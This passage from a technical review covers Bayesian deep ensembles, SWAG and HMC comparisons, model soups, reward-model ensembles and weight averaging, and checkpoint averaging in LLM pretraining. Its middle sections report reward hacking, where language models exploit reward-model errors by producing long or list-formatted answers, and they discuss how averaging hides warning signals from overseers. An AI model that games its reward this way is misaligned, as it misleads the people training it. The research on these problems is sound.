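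Much of SWAG's advantage on familiar images may come from the centre of its distribution rather than from its samples. SWAG's calibrated NLL on this network fell from 0.700 with 10 samples to 0.667 with 100. Maddox and colleagues had obtained 0.677 from the SWA average alone, after temperature scaling. On this scale, one averaged network would also match roughly three independent ones. This comparison is rough, because the two groups trained their networks differently and Ashukha and colleagues left SWA out of their study.

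Temperature scaling could also help SWAG. Maddox and colleagues compared SWA with temperature scaling to SWAG without it, which may understate how well SWAG performs on CIFAR and ImageNet. Their STL-10 results are less affected, because temperature scaling helped little there.

Another result makes it hard to treat a good NLL as evidence of a good posterior. Ashukha and colleagues ran a single ImageNet network on 50 random crops and reflections of each image and averaged the predictions. The network's calibrated NLL fell from 0.938 to 0.805, the same as for an ensemble of ten independent networks given only the central crop. All 50 predictions came from the same weights, so the improvement did not come from accounting for uncertainty about the weights.

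### Whether a deep ensemble is Bayesian

Ovadia and colleagues treated deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian method that beat the Bayesian ones. Wilson and Izmailov accepted the results but objected to the label "non-Bayesian". They argued that the Bayesian model average depends on weight settings that give different predictions, so networks trained from different random starts can approximate it better than the methods that Ovadia and colleagues called Bayesian, which concentrate on one basin.

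They tested this on a small regression problem, where they could approximate the true answer by combining 200 long runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampler that is accurate but needs a lot of computation. In the gaps between clusters of data, an ensemble of 50 independently trained networks gave predictions with about as much uncertainty as the HMC reference, while variational inference gave far too little. Adding networks to the ensemble quickly brought its predictions closer to the reference, but drawing more samples from the variational distribution made almost no difference.

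Deep ensembles can misrepresent the posterior because random starts need not reach solutions in proportion to their posterior probability. Suppose one basin holds 90% of the posterior probability and gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, while another holds 10% and gives 0.2. The Bayesian answer is 0.83. If random starts reach both basins equally often, the ensemble approaches 0.55, and adding networks won't correct the error. Wilson and Izmailov argue that wide regions of low loss dominate the posterior because they have much more volume. Training may favour these regions too, but a deep ensemble does not measure their volume.

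Their own method, MultiSWAG, fills in some of that volume. It runs SWAG from M random starts and uses the equal mixture

(1/M) Σ Normal(w̄ₘ, Σₘ)

where w̄ₘ and Σₘ are the mean and covariance from run m. A cheaper version, MultiSWA, keeps only the means and averages the predictions of the M resulting networks. Training takes no longer than for a deep ensemble, but with 20 samples per run, the number they used, ten runs produce 200 networks to evaluate on every input.

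On blurred CIFAR-10 images, MultiSWA and MultiSWAG both had a lower NLL than deep ensembles with only a few runs. When the blur was strong, MultiSWAG's NLL was still much lower even with many runs. Results were similar for other corruptions. This fits Fort and colleagues' finding that variety within and between runs both help. MultiSWA makes the same number of predictions as a deep ensemble, so its lower NLL must come from better members.

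### Comparing cheap methods with a near-exact posterior

A toy regression can't show how close deep ensembles are to the posterior of a real image classifier, so Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on a 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*. HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a surface whose height is the negative log of the posterior. Each iteration gives the particle a random push, follows its path in many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the endpoint by a rule that corrects for the finite step size.

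The path must be long enough that the particle's final position does not depend on where it started. For a Gaussian with standard deviation α, the ideal length is πα/2, a quarter of an oscillation. The researchers assumed that the prior determines the scale of the posterior, so they set α to the prior's standard deviation, √(1/5). With a step size of 10⁻⁵, each iteration took 70,248 steps, and each step required the gradient over the whole training set. They ran three chains of 290 iterations and dropped the first 50 of each, which left 720 samples. The computation equaled more than 60 million epochs of ordinary training.

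Even that did not explore every weight fully, and some weights had clearly different distributions in different chains. The predictions were more consistent. A standard diagnostic found little difference between the chains for 91% of the predicted probabilities. HMC is therefore a better reference for the posterior's predictions than for the posterior over the weights.

In the next table, agreement is the share of CIFAR-10 test images on which a method's top label matches HMC's. Distance is the total variation between the method's class probabilities and HMC's, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two. All accuracies are lower than usual because the researchers trained without data augmentation.

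| | Accuracy, % | Agreement with HMC, % | Distance from HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images, % | Distance on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 94.0 | 0.074 | 70.9 | 0.133 |
| Single network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 0.190 | 71.0 | 0.334 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5 | 91.5 | 0.115 | 77.0 | 0.220 |
| Variational inference | 86.5 | 88.8 | 0.136 | 75.4 | 0.245 |
| SGLD | 89.3 | 91.5 | 0.110 | 78.8 | 0.214 |
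| SGLD with momentum | 89.4 | 92.0 | 0.109 | 78.2 | 0.203 |
| The same with a cyclical rate | 89.6 | 92.7 | 0.099 | 76.4 | 0.194 |
| The same with a preconditioner | 87.5 | 91.0 | 0.111 | 73.4 | 0.205 |

The cyclical sampler came closest to HMC. The deep ensemble was about as close as plain SGLD and clearly closer than variational inference. At least for this network, this supports Wilson and Izmailov, who reject the view that deep ensembles are the non-Bayesian option. But no method that used less compute than HMC was as close to it as the HMC chains were to one another, and the deep ensemble's predictions were more confident than HMC's.

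There is no such test for snapshot ensembles, which lack the cyclical sampler's added noise. Izmailov and colleagues compared SWAG with HMC only in regressions on five small datasets with a one-layer network. HMC generally did better, although SWAG had a slightly lower squared error on one dataset.

### Why the posterior did badly on corrupted images

HMC was the most accurate method on clean images. On corrupted images, however, a closer approximation to the posterior made predictions worse. HMC was no better there than a single network and six percentage points worse than the deep ensemble, and the cyclical sampler, which came closest to HMC, was less accurate than plain SGLD.

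*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* traces the problem to patterns that hold for every training input. Suppose that p·x = c for some direction p and every training input x. The simplest case is a pixel that is always black. If we add t × p to the weights w of a first-layer unit, its signal becomes

(w + tp)·x = w·x + tc

The signal changes only by the constant tc, which the unit's bias can cancel. The data therefore carry no information about t, so its posterior is the same as its prior. A corruption that breaks the pattern makes p·x vary, so the random value of t affects the predictions.

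The second weight of the two-weight model works this way. Suppose there were 100 such weights, each with a prior standard deviation of 3, and a corruption turned all their inputs from 0 to 1. They would add a random number with standard deviation 30 to a logit of 2. A single posterior sample would favour "yes" only about 53% of the time, and the mean prediction would also be about 0.53. In an ordinary network, weight decay would have pushed the same weights to zero, and the prediction would still be 0.881. Ignoring the extra inputs is correct if they are irrelevant to the answer. The mean over enough samples would still slightly favour "yes" in this linear model, but that isn't guaranteed in a deep network.

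The posterior isn't miscalculated here. The prior allows large weights on a pixel that never changes, and the data can't rule them out. The proposed remedy is a different prior for the first layer,

Normal(0, αΣ + εI)

where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, α sets the scale and ε is small. Along a direction in which the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only ε, so those weights stay close to zero. For convolutional networks, Σ is the covariance of the small image patches that each filter sees.

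Izmailov and colleagues found that lowering the posterior's temperature also made it more robust to noise, which fits this account. At temperature T, the variance along an undetermined direction is T times the prior variance, so a lower temperature shrinks the random part.

These results show that the deep ensemble's accuracy on corrupted images can't come from approximating the posterior, because HMC approximates it better and was less accurate. Late checkpoints should benefit from weight decay in the same way as independent networks, but with less disagreement among their predictions. HMC was still good at recognising unfamiliar images. Its AUROC for separating SVHN from CIFAR-10 was 0.881, against 0.853 for the deep ensemble, although a specialised detector reached 0.991.

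### Five networks in one basin

The comparisons with deep ensembles had suggested that a good ensemble needs members from different basins. Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, tested this by building ensembles of five whose members all had to stay in one. Using a 20-layer residual network, they compared several methods:

- For the checkpoint ensemble, they trained one network normally, then continued at a constant learning rate and saved four more checkpoints. On CIFAR-100, these were 190 epochs apart, as long as a full training run.
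- For late branching, they trained one network for part of the run, then split it into five copies that saw the data in different orders. On CIFAR-100, the split came after 40 of the 190 epochs.
- For the distilled ensemble, they branched in the same way but also trained each copy to imitate a different independently trained network.

To check that the members shared a basin, they averaged the weights of all five in random proportions. On CIFAR-100, the averages of independent networks were about 68 percentage points less accurate than the networks themselves. For the other three ensembles, the averages were slightly more accurate than the members. The next table gives the ensembles' accuracy in percent. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

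| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single independent network (mean) | 93.0 | 73.4 | 55.4 |
| Checkpoints of one run | 94.0 | 75.0 | 58.4 |
| Late branching | 94.2 | 75.9 | 59.8 |
| Late branching with distillation | 94.5 | 77.6 | 62.6 |
| Independent runs | 94.4 | 78.2 | 62.9 |

On CIFAR-10, all the ensembles did about equally well. On CIFAR-100, the checkpoints achieved about a third of the gain from independent runs, and late branching achieved just over half. The checkpoints saved no training compute here, because the single run was as long as five ordinary ones. A checkpoint ensemble from a run of normal length might do worse.

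Distillation recovered about three quarters of the remaining gap on CIFAR-100. A single basin can therefore contain five networks that together are almost as accurate as five independent ones. Distillation still needs the independent runs, since they supply the networks to imitate. Lion and colleagues presented the method as a study of the loss surface and acknowledged its inefficiency. Neither of their methods found such a good set of networks without information from other basins.

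The result also does not show that distillation made the members more varied. On CIFAR-100, distillation raised the members' average accuracy from 73.5% to 75.3%. The late-branched ensemble was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than its average member, and the distilled ensemble was 2.2 points more accurate than its own. Almost all of the improvement could therefore have come from better members. The pattern was the same on Tiny ImageNet, where the late-branched ensemble gained 4.0 points over its average member and the distilled ensemble gained 3.9.

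Lion and colleagues considered a related explanation, that distillation is simply a good regulariser. As a control, they distilled the members of an ordinary deep ensemble. The members improved by about 1.8 points but the ensemble by only 0.3, so the researchers concluded that distillation had transferred knowledge from other basins to the single-basin ensemble. This is reasonable evidence, but the independent ensemble may have had less room to improve. Distillation also worked less well for vision transformers, where it closed only about 43% of the gap between late branching and independent runs on CIFAR-100.

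The apparent conflict with Fort and colleagues arises mostly because the exploration began at different points in training. Fort and colleagues sampled around networks that had finished training, whereas late branching leaves the copies most of the run to diverge. Lion and colleagues varied the branching point and found that later splits kept the copies better connected but made their predictions more alike. Checkpoints saved near the end of a normal run have even less time to diverge.

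## Averaged reward models and the lost warning signal (2022 to 2026)

Fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained network is a form of late branching. The copies usually stay in the same basin, so developers can average their weights instead of keeping every copy and comparing outputs. The choice matters for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. If r(x, y) is its score for answer y to prompt x, its probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is

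σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ is the logistic function. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty on its KL divergence from the starting model. A simpler method, best-of-n, leaves the language model alone, generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score.

A search for answers that the reward model scores highly also finds answers that it overrates. For example, the language model may learn to write long or repetitive answers that score well but that people dislike. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats it as a problem of making decisions with a misspecified model. The reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and it can be a bad target even if it fits their past choices well.

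### Combining several scores

According to *RewardUQ* (2026), ensembles are the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, which is measured by the variance across members. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine the members' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance.

Suppose five reward models score four answers, A to D, and only A is good. One model overrates B, and all five overrate C. Four overrate D, but the fifth has learned to detect D's flaw. The last column uses λ = 0.5.

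| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.00 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 7 | 2.2 | 1 | −0.68 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.00 |
| D | 3, 3, 3, 3, −3 | 1.8 | −3 | −1.08 |

The mean ranks B above A, and the two cautious rules correct this. No rule corrects C.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. For k members with scores Rᵢ, it is

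−β log((1/k) Σ exp(−Rᵢ/β))

where β is the weight of the KL penalty. As β grows, the result approaches the mean, and as β shrinks it approaches the minimum. The first two terms of its expansion are the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance. With β = 1, the full formula gives B a score of 1.22. The variance-penalised score of −0.68 is lower than any member's score, so the shortened formula can overreact to a single outlier.

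In a recent test, the choice of rule made little difference. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, used five judges to pick among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The chosen answer was correct for 10.0% of the problems with the plain mean and 10.8% with either the minimum or an uncertainty-penalised score, a difference well within the margin of error. Using five judges raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over a single judge on average. But the language model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the items, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference between the rules.

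The cautious rules had looked better in 2023. Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion weights in place of people, both to label the training comparisons and to judge the results. They trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models that differed only in random seed, and generated up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With 44-million-weight members, all three rules raised the final score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were swapped. With the swapped labels, using the mean eventually lowered that score as the number of answers grew, but using either of the other two rules did not.

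In reinforcement learning, taking the minimum reward across the ensemble or penalizing variance prevented such a decline when combined with a KL penalty of weight 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. These results may overstate the benefit of the two cautious rules, because randomly swapped labels tend to produce errors that differ between ensemble members.

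### Model soups

Merging the reward models would avoid having to run all of them on every answer. In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues showed that weight averaging can work across separate fine-tuning runs as well as along a single run. They called the averaged networks model soups. A uniform soup averages every model, whereas their greedy soup selects the ingredients:

1. Rank the fine-tuned models by accuracy on held-out data and start with the best.
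2. Add the next model to the average, and keep it only if held-out accuracy does not fall.
3. Continue to the end of the list.

The selective average that reached 81.03% on ImageNet was a greedy soup of five of the 72 models. A uniform soup of all 72 reached 79.97%, slightly less than the best single model. On five altered versions of ImageNet, which include sketches and unusual views, the uniform soup averaged 51.45%, the greedy soup 50.75% and the best single model 47.83%.

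Soups need a shared pretrained start because networks trained from scratch usually settle in different basins. Wortsman and colleagues cite a finding by Jonathan Frankle and colleagues that two ImageNet networks can start from identical random weights, see the data in different orders, and end up so far apart that averaging their weights gives a model no better than chance. Soups avoid this by branching later. The models share their pretraining, and fine-tuning moves the weights so little that they usually stay in the same basin. A high learning rate can still move a model out of the basin, but the greedy recipe tends to reject such models.

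Wortsman and colleagues compared a model soup and an ensemble of the same 20 models, which differed only in random seed. Only the ensemble improved calibration.

### Merging reward models

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) applied weight averaging to reward models that score summaries of Reddit posts. They fine-tuned up to ten copies of one language model on the same comparisons between summaries, varying the data order, learning rate and dropout rate, then averaged the weights of the best ones.

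Ramé and colleagues also made the reward models more varied by starting them from different checkpoints, saved after 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps of the run in which the language model learned to write summaries. The resulting reward models differed more but were still close enough to average. Averaging two checkpoints from a single reward model's own run gave worse results. They concluded that early checkpoints in such a run were too inaccurate and late ones too similar.

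To test resistance to bad labels, "WARM: On the Benefits of Weight Averaged Reward Models" swapped 25% of the training labels and compared averaging the weights of two reward models with averaging their scores. The weight average reproduced fewer of the wrong labels. It was also more accurate on summaries from other language models, but only by about one percentage point.

Averaging the weights and averaging the scores agree to first order, so the difference has to come from higher-order terms. Ramé and colleagues explain it with a simplified two-layer network, in which the first layer selects features and the second weights them. If a fraction p of the runs learn a feature, averaging the scores gives that feature a strength of p. Averaging the weights gives it a strength of p², because each layer is averaged separately and the two averages are then multiplied. A feature that every run learns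 keeps its full strength under both methods, while one that a tenth of the runs learn falls to 0.1 in the ensemble and 0.01 in the averaged network. Features that help a network memorise a particular wrong label probably differ from run to run, so weight averaging suppresses them.

In this simplified picture, an averaged reward model would handle answer B better than the ensemble mean does. The one model's mistaken bonus of 6 points would shrink to 0.24, giving B a score of 1.24, below A's 2. But weight averaging favours whatever most runs learned, whether or not it is correct, so it would also shrink the fifth model's valid penalty on answer D. D would then score 2.76 and beat A, although the ensemble mean ranks D below A.

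In the main result, a language model trained by reinforcement learning against an average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained against the best single reward model. It won 99.8% of comparisons with the model it started from. In best-of-n selection, summaries chosen by the six-model average beat randomly chosen ones up to 92.5% of the time.

These are large gains, but the judge was the same large language model that had labelled the training data, so the win rates do not directly measure human preferences. Weight averaging beat score averaging when each used two models, but the researchers did not train against larger ensembles because of the compute required, and they did not try taking the minimum score across models or penalizing variance. Weight averaging delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Using ten models instead of six postponed the decline further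 but did not raise the peak.

### Errors that every member shares

Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every reward model relies on summary length, their average probably will too. Results in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) suggest that shared errors are hard to avoid even with very different models. The reward was the average log-probability that four language models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, gave to "Yes" when judging a solution. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose at first, but with extended training it fell while the average reward kept rising.

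*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the reward models' errors cancel on average, adding more of them to the ensemble brings the trained language model's true reward towards the optimum, with a gap that shrinks as 1/√n for n reward models. It also proves that when the reward models share a bias, training converges to the language model that is optimal for the biased score.

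Afrin and Shihab worked out how much of this error an overseer could see. Take J judges whose errors have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, and define disagreement as the variance across their scores for one answer. Once the judges use a common scale,

variance of the mean's error = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

expected disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

The variance among the judges and the error variance left in their mean add up to σ², so disagreement doesn't reflect the error that survives averaging. With five judges and uncorrelated errors, 80% of the variance appears as disagreement and 20% remains in the mean. With a correlation of 0.9, only 8% appears as disagreement and 92% remains. As the judges become more alike, the mean becomes less accurate while the disagreement that would warn of this shrinks. In one of the paper's tests with real models, four judges were equivalent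 to only about 1.5 independent ones.

No analysis of the scores alone can solve this. If we raise an answer's true quality by some amount and lower every judge's error by the same amount, the scores don't change. Five scores of 3 could therefore mean a good answer or a shared mistake, as with answer C. Telling the two apart requires outside evidence, such as a verified solution or a person's judgement.

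More varied ensemble members do help. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task. The 25 reward models for each size and task had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data. But when two models from different pretraining runs were each used to pick the best of 16 answers, their choices differed more than half the time.

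In best-of-n selection of summaries, ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining seeds beat the starting model's output 90% of the time. Ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning seed won 87.3% of the time, and single reward models 85.3%. The judge was a larger T5 model trained on the same comparisons. With a separate language model, PaLM 2, as the judge, different pretraining seeds again had an advantage on summaries, but there was no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble in best-of-n selection of dialogue answers.

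Even separately pretrained ensemble members shared exploitable errors. After training against such an ensemble, an assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length. In another task that rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the answers far from those in the original comparisons, into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

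Weight averaging requires models that start from the same pretrained weights, but in these results the most useful variety came from models that started from different ones.

### What an overseer loses

One of the ensemble's five models scores answer D far below the others, which is a clear warning. An overseer could respond by lowering the reward, discarding the answer or asking a person to look at it. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) proposes consulting a stronger model instead. An overseer with only the averaged reward model sees a score of 2.76 and has no reason to do any of these things.

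The averaged model still provides one measure of uncertainty, the gap between two answers' scores. D scores 0.76 higher than A, which gives a 68% probability that people prefer D. *RewardUQ* points out that this kind of gap describes uncertainty about which answer people prefer but doesn't model uncertainty about the true reward. In the ensemble, four models put the probability at 73% and the fifth puts it at less than 1%, but the gap could also be 0.76 if all five put it at 68%.

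The warning's practical usefulness is less clear. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) tested whether uncertainty estimates could identify the half of the answers that a reward model scores most reliably. Deep ensembles and other standard methods generally did better than random selection on three preference datasets, but results varied by dataset and measure. Afrin and Shihab also cite a 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, in which ensemble uncertainty was only weakly related to error, and using it to choose new training examples worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected this was because the ensemble members shared one pretrained model.

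### Keeping the plausible alternatives

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, give a more general argument for keeping separate models. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories of the world. All the theories fit the data equally well, and one is correct. If the member with the correct theory is in the minority, a vote can approve a harmful action. The committee's highest estimate of the probability of harm is never below the true probability, because the correct theory's estimate is among those considered.

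When the theories are not equally plausible, their method ranks them from highest to lowest posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the total probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest harm estimate among the theories it keeps.

Suppose four theories have posterior probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the probability of harm from an action under each is 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.90, respectively. The posterior average is 0.0635, so a rule that blocks actions with a probability of harm above 0.1 would allow this one. With α = 0.04, the method keeps all four theories, and the bound of 0.90 blocks the action. With α = 0.1, it drops the fourth theory, and the bound falls to 0.05, which is lower than the average.

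If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true chance of harm never exceeds the bound. If the four theories started out equally probable and δ = 0.2, α must be less than 0.05, so with α = 0.04 the bound holds with a probability of at least 80%.

This argument is strongest when the data cannot distinguish between two theories. One theory might predict whether harm occurs, and the other whether the system records it. Both fit equally well until the recording fails, so more data from before that point does not help identify the correct one. If tampering with the record is harm under the first theory, a system that keeps both theories can avoid tampering.

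The experimental results were mixed. Bengio and colleagues simulated an agent that chose among ten actions and "died" if its reward exceeded a threshold. There were only 1,024 possible reward rules, so they could compute the posterior exactly. A small α blocked almost every action, which prevented most deaths but left the agent with little reward. Intermediate values of α performed about as well as blocking actions by the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. These results only weakly support preferring the maximum to the mean. But both methods require separate theories, because the posterior average is an average of the theories' predictions.

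The guarantee does not apply to an ensemble of reward models, because it requires the true theory to be among the candidates, and a handful of fine-tuned networks may all be wrong in the same way. Their posterior probabilities are also unknown. Bengio and colleagues list computing the posterior, limiting excessive caution and correcting for errors in learned estimates as open problems. They also ask how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimator, which is the same problem as reward hacking.

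### The case for one cheap score

These difficulties make a reasonable case for averaged reward models. Training needs a score for every answer, and the plain mean has often worked about as well as more cautious rules. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between ways of combining scores, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. Ramé and colleagues cite that finding to defend giving up information about disagreement between models. A developer who wants only a training signal may therefore lose little by merging the models, and gains some resistance to bad labels.

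The saving in compute is a weaker argument, because it is possible to keep several scores without several full reward models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) puts the storage for ten separate reward models with about 2 billion weights each at roughly 90 GB, compared with 9.34 GB in total for ten small output layers on one frozen network. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three output layers on a shared network performed about as well as three full reward models.

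However, output layers on one network share nearly all of their processing, so they probably share more errors than separate models do. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a comparison in which ensembles of low-rank adapters, which can change the network's internal processing, resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of output layers.

Developers who average their reward models can also keep the originals, which are already trained. In best-of-64 selection with six reward models, scoring every answer with all six takes 384 network runs, while scoring every answer with the averaged model and checking only the winner with the six originals takes 70. That check could catch an answer like D, whose flaw one model detects, but not one like C, which all the models overrate.

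## Averaging checkpoints of large language models (2023 to 2026)

Developers of large language models now average late checkpoints from the main training run to get one good set of weights, which they release as the finished model. Averaging removes gradient noise from the weights and often lets developers skip part or all of the usual reduction in learning rate. The procedure does not take into account how much the checkpoints' predictions differ.

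### Training without a fixed end

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over billions or trillions of tokens of text. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end so that the weights settle, which means they have to decide beforehand when the run will stop. If they later find better data or more computing time, they must either continue at the low rate or go back to an earlier checkpoint and lower the rate again from there.

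In the warmup-stable-decay schedule, the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and falls only at the end. Developers can extend the constant phase for as long as they like, but each model they want to release still needs its own decay. Averaging checkpoints from the constant phase requires no further training.

In 2022, Jean Kaddour proposed latest weight averaging (LAWA) to shorten the training of image and language networks. It takes an equal average of a fixed number of recent checkpoints. Sunny Sanyal and colleagues studied it in the pretraining of large language models in 2023. *Trajectory Soup* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sanyal's group found faster convergence and better results on downstream tasks, with larger gains when the learning rate was high and the checkpoints were far enough apart. Both conditions make sense if averaging works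 by removing noise.

Several groups then treated averaging as a replacement for decay. According to *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining* (Ousherovitch and Wang, 2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues showed in 2024 that SWA can replace the final decay. Pre-trained model averaging, by Yunshui Li and colleagues (2025), merges checkpoints of both dense models and mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network on each token. Li and colleagues related averages from the constant phase to the effect of decay, also called annealing. In 2026 Changxin Tian and colleagues published warmup-stable-merge (WSM), which omits the decay and weights the averaged checkpoints to imitate it. Alexandru Meterez and colleagues, also in 2026, combined averaging with learning-rate schedules that do not depend on the length of the run.

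If averaging and decay do the same job, doing both should add little, which fits the slight gain that Niccolò Ajroldi and colleagues reported in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*

### From checkpoint weights to learning rates

Sandler and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that an equal average of SGD iterates acts much like a linearly falling learning rate. The argument extends to unequal shares and, as Tian and colleagues apply it, to whole intervals between checkpoints. Let w₀ be the model's weights at the start of the averaging window and w₁ to wₖ the checkpoints saved after it. The update uⱼ = wⱼ − wⱼ₋₁ is the total movement between two saves, which may cover hundreds of training steps. Every checkpoint is the starting point plus all the updates so far:

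wᵢ = w₀ + u₁ + … + uᵢ

Now give checkpoint i a share cᵢ of the average, with the shares adding up to 1. The update uⱼ is part of checkpoint j and of every later one, so it enters the average with their combined share:

Σ cᵢwᵢ = w₀ + Σ mⱼuⱼ, where mⱼ = cⱼ + cⱼ₊₁ + … + cₖ

Averaging four checkpoints equally gives the same model as replaying the recorded updates with those before the first checkpoint at full size and those in the next three intervals multiplied by 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

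A developer can also calculate the shares from the multipliers, using cⱼ = mⱼ − mⱼ₊₁, and so imitate any schedule that starts at 1 and never rises. The table lists the shares and multipliers for four checkpoints, from oldest to newest.

| Rule | Shares | Multipliers on the updates |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 |
| Rising with recency | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 1, 0.90, 0.70, 0.40 |
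| Halving with each step back | 0.07, 0.13, 0.27, 0.53 | 1, 0.93, 0.80, 0.53 |
| Falling with recency | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 1, 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |

Giving recent checkpoints more weight thus corresponds to a mild learning-rate decay that comes late. Imitating a decay that drops quickly at first requires giving the oldest checkpoint the largest weight.

### Why a merge is not a real decay

The identity is exact, but it applies to updates already made, using gradients computed at the points the full-rate run visited. A run with a falling learning rate would have reached different points after its first shortened step, so its later gradients would have been different too.

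A model with a single weight w shows the difference. Its loss is ½w², which is lowest at w = 0. Gradient descent starts at w₀ = 1 and takes four steps without noise, each of which multiplies w by 1 minus the learning rate.

| | Learning rate 0.1 | Learning rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Last weight of the full-rate run | 0.656 | 0.063 |
| Equal average of its four checkpoints | 0.774 | 0.234 |
| Real decay, with the rate times 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.771 | 0.205 |

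The average does not get as far as the decayed run. The full-rate run was already closer to the minimum, where gradients are smaller, so its later updates were smaller than a slower run's would have been. At the lower learning rate, the gap is only 0.003. When there is no noise to remove, the last weight of the full-rate run beats both the average and the decayed run, because averaging and decay both give up progress.

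In *QAM*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2026) found checkpoint shares that close this gap. Their rule, quadratic-accurate merging (QAM), treats each multiplier mⱼ as the probability that update j happens, independently of the others. The share of checkpoint i is the probability that exactly i updates happen. For the multipliers 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, the shares are 0.094, 0.406, 0.406 and 0.094, and they reproduce the decayed run exactly in both columns of the table. Wang, Kong and colleagues proved that no other rule based on the multipliers alone reproduces the decayed run exactly for every quadratic loss.

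For other losses, the checkpoints may not contain enough information to determine where a decayed run would end. The same paper constructs pairs of smooth, strongly convex losses on which ordinary gradient descent produces identical checkpoints, gradients and loss values, but the decayed runs would end at different points. The distance between those points is of the order of the step size cubed, so no method that uses only the saved history can have a smaller order of error in the worst case. Training language models adds further complications because it is noisy and uses optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient using past gradients.

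### How much the shares and the window matter

Wang, Kong and colleagues compared QAM with WSM on public checkpoints of two models, SmolLM3 (3 billion weights) and OpenEuroLLM Prelude (9 billion), saved while the learning rate was constant. The windows ranged from 5 to 15 checkpoints for SmolLM3 and from 10 to 40 for Prelude, and the longest covered 1.40 and 1.56 trillion tokens, respectively. They tested three decay curves on 15 tasks in six groups of abilities.

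In the short windows, the two rules typically differed by about 0.35 points and QAM scored lower in 21 of 36 comparisons, so the choice of shares seems to matter little there. QAM scored higher in 28 of 36 comparisons in the middle windows and in 29 of 36 in the long ones. Its largest gain came in mathematics with Prelude's longest window, where it led by 33 to 36 points, partly because the WSM model failed to generate proper answers. Merging across so much high-rate training can apparently damage a model.

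QAM may have outperformed WSM because it averages checkpoints that lie closer together, rather than because it approximates decay better. For a linear decay, WSM gives every checkpoint an equal share, while QAM keeps the same average age but concentrates the shares around the middle of the window. With 15 checkpoints, the standard deviation of the checkpoint positions is about 1.6 under QAM and 4.3 under WSM. The experiments did not include the decayed runs that both rules are meant to approximate. Other shares with the same mean and spread also gave different scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so matching the decay to second order does not determine the result.

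The comparison with single checkpoints is easier to interpret. Write Δᵢ for the deviation of checkpoint i from the equal average w̄, and H for the Hessian. For a quadratic loss L,

(1/n) Σ L(wᵢ) = L(w̄) + (1/2n) Σ ΔᵢᵀHΔᵢ

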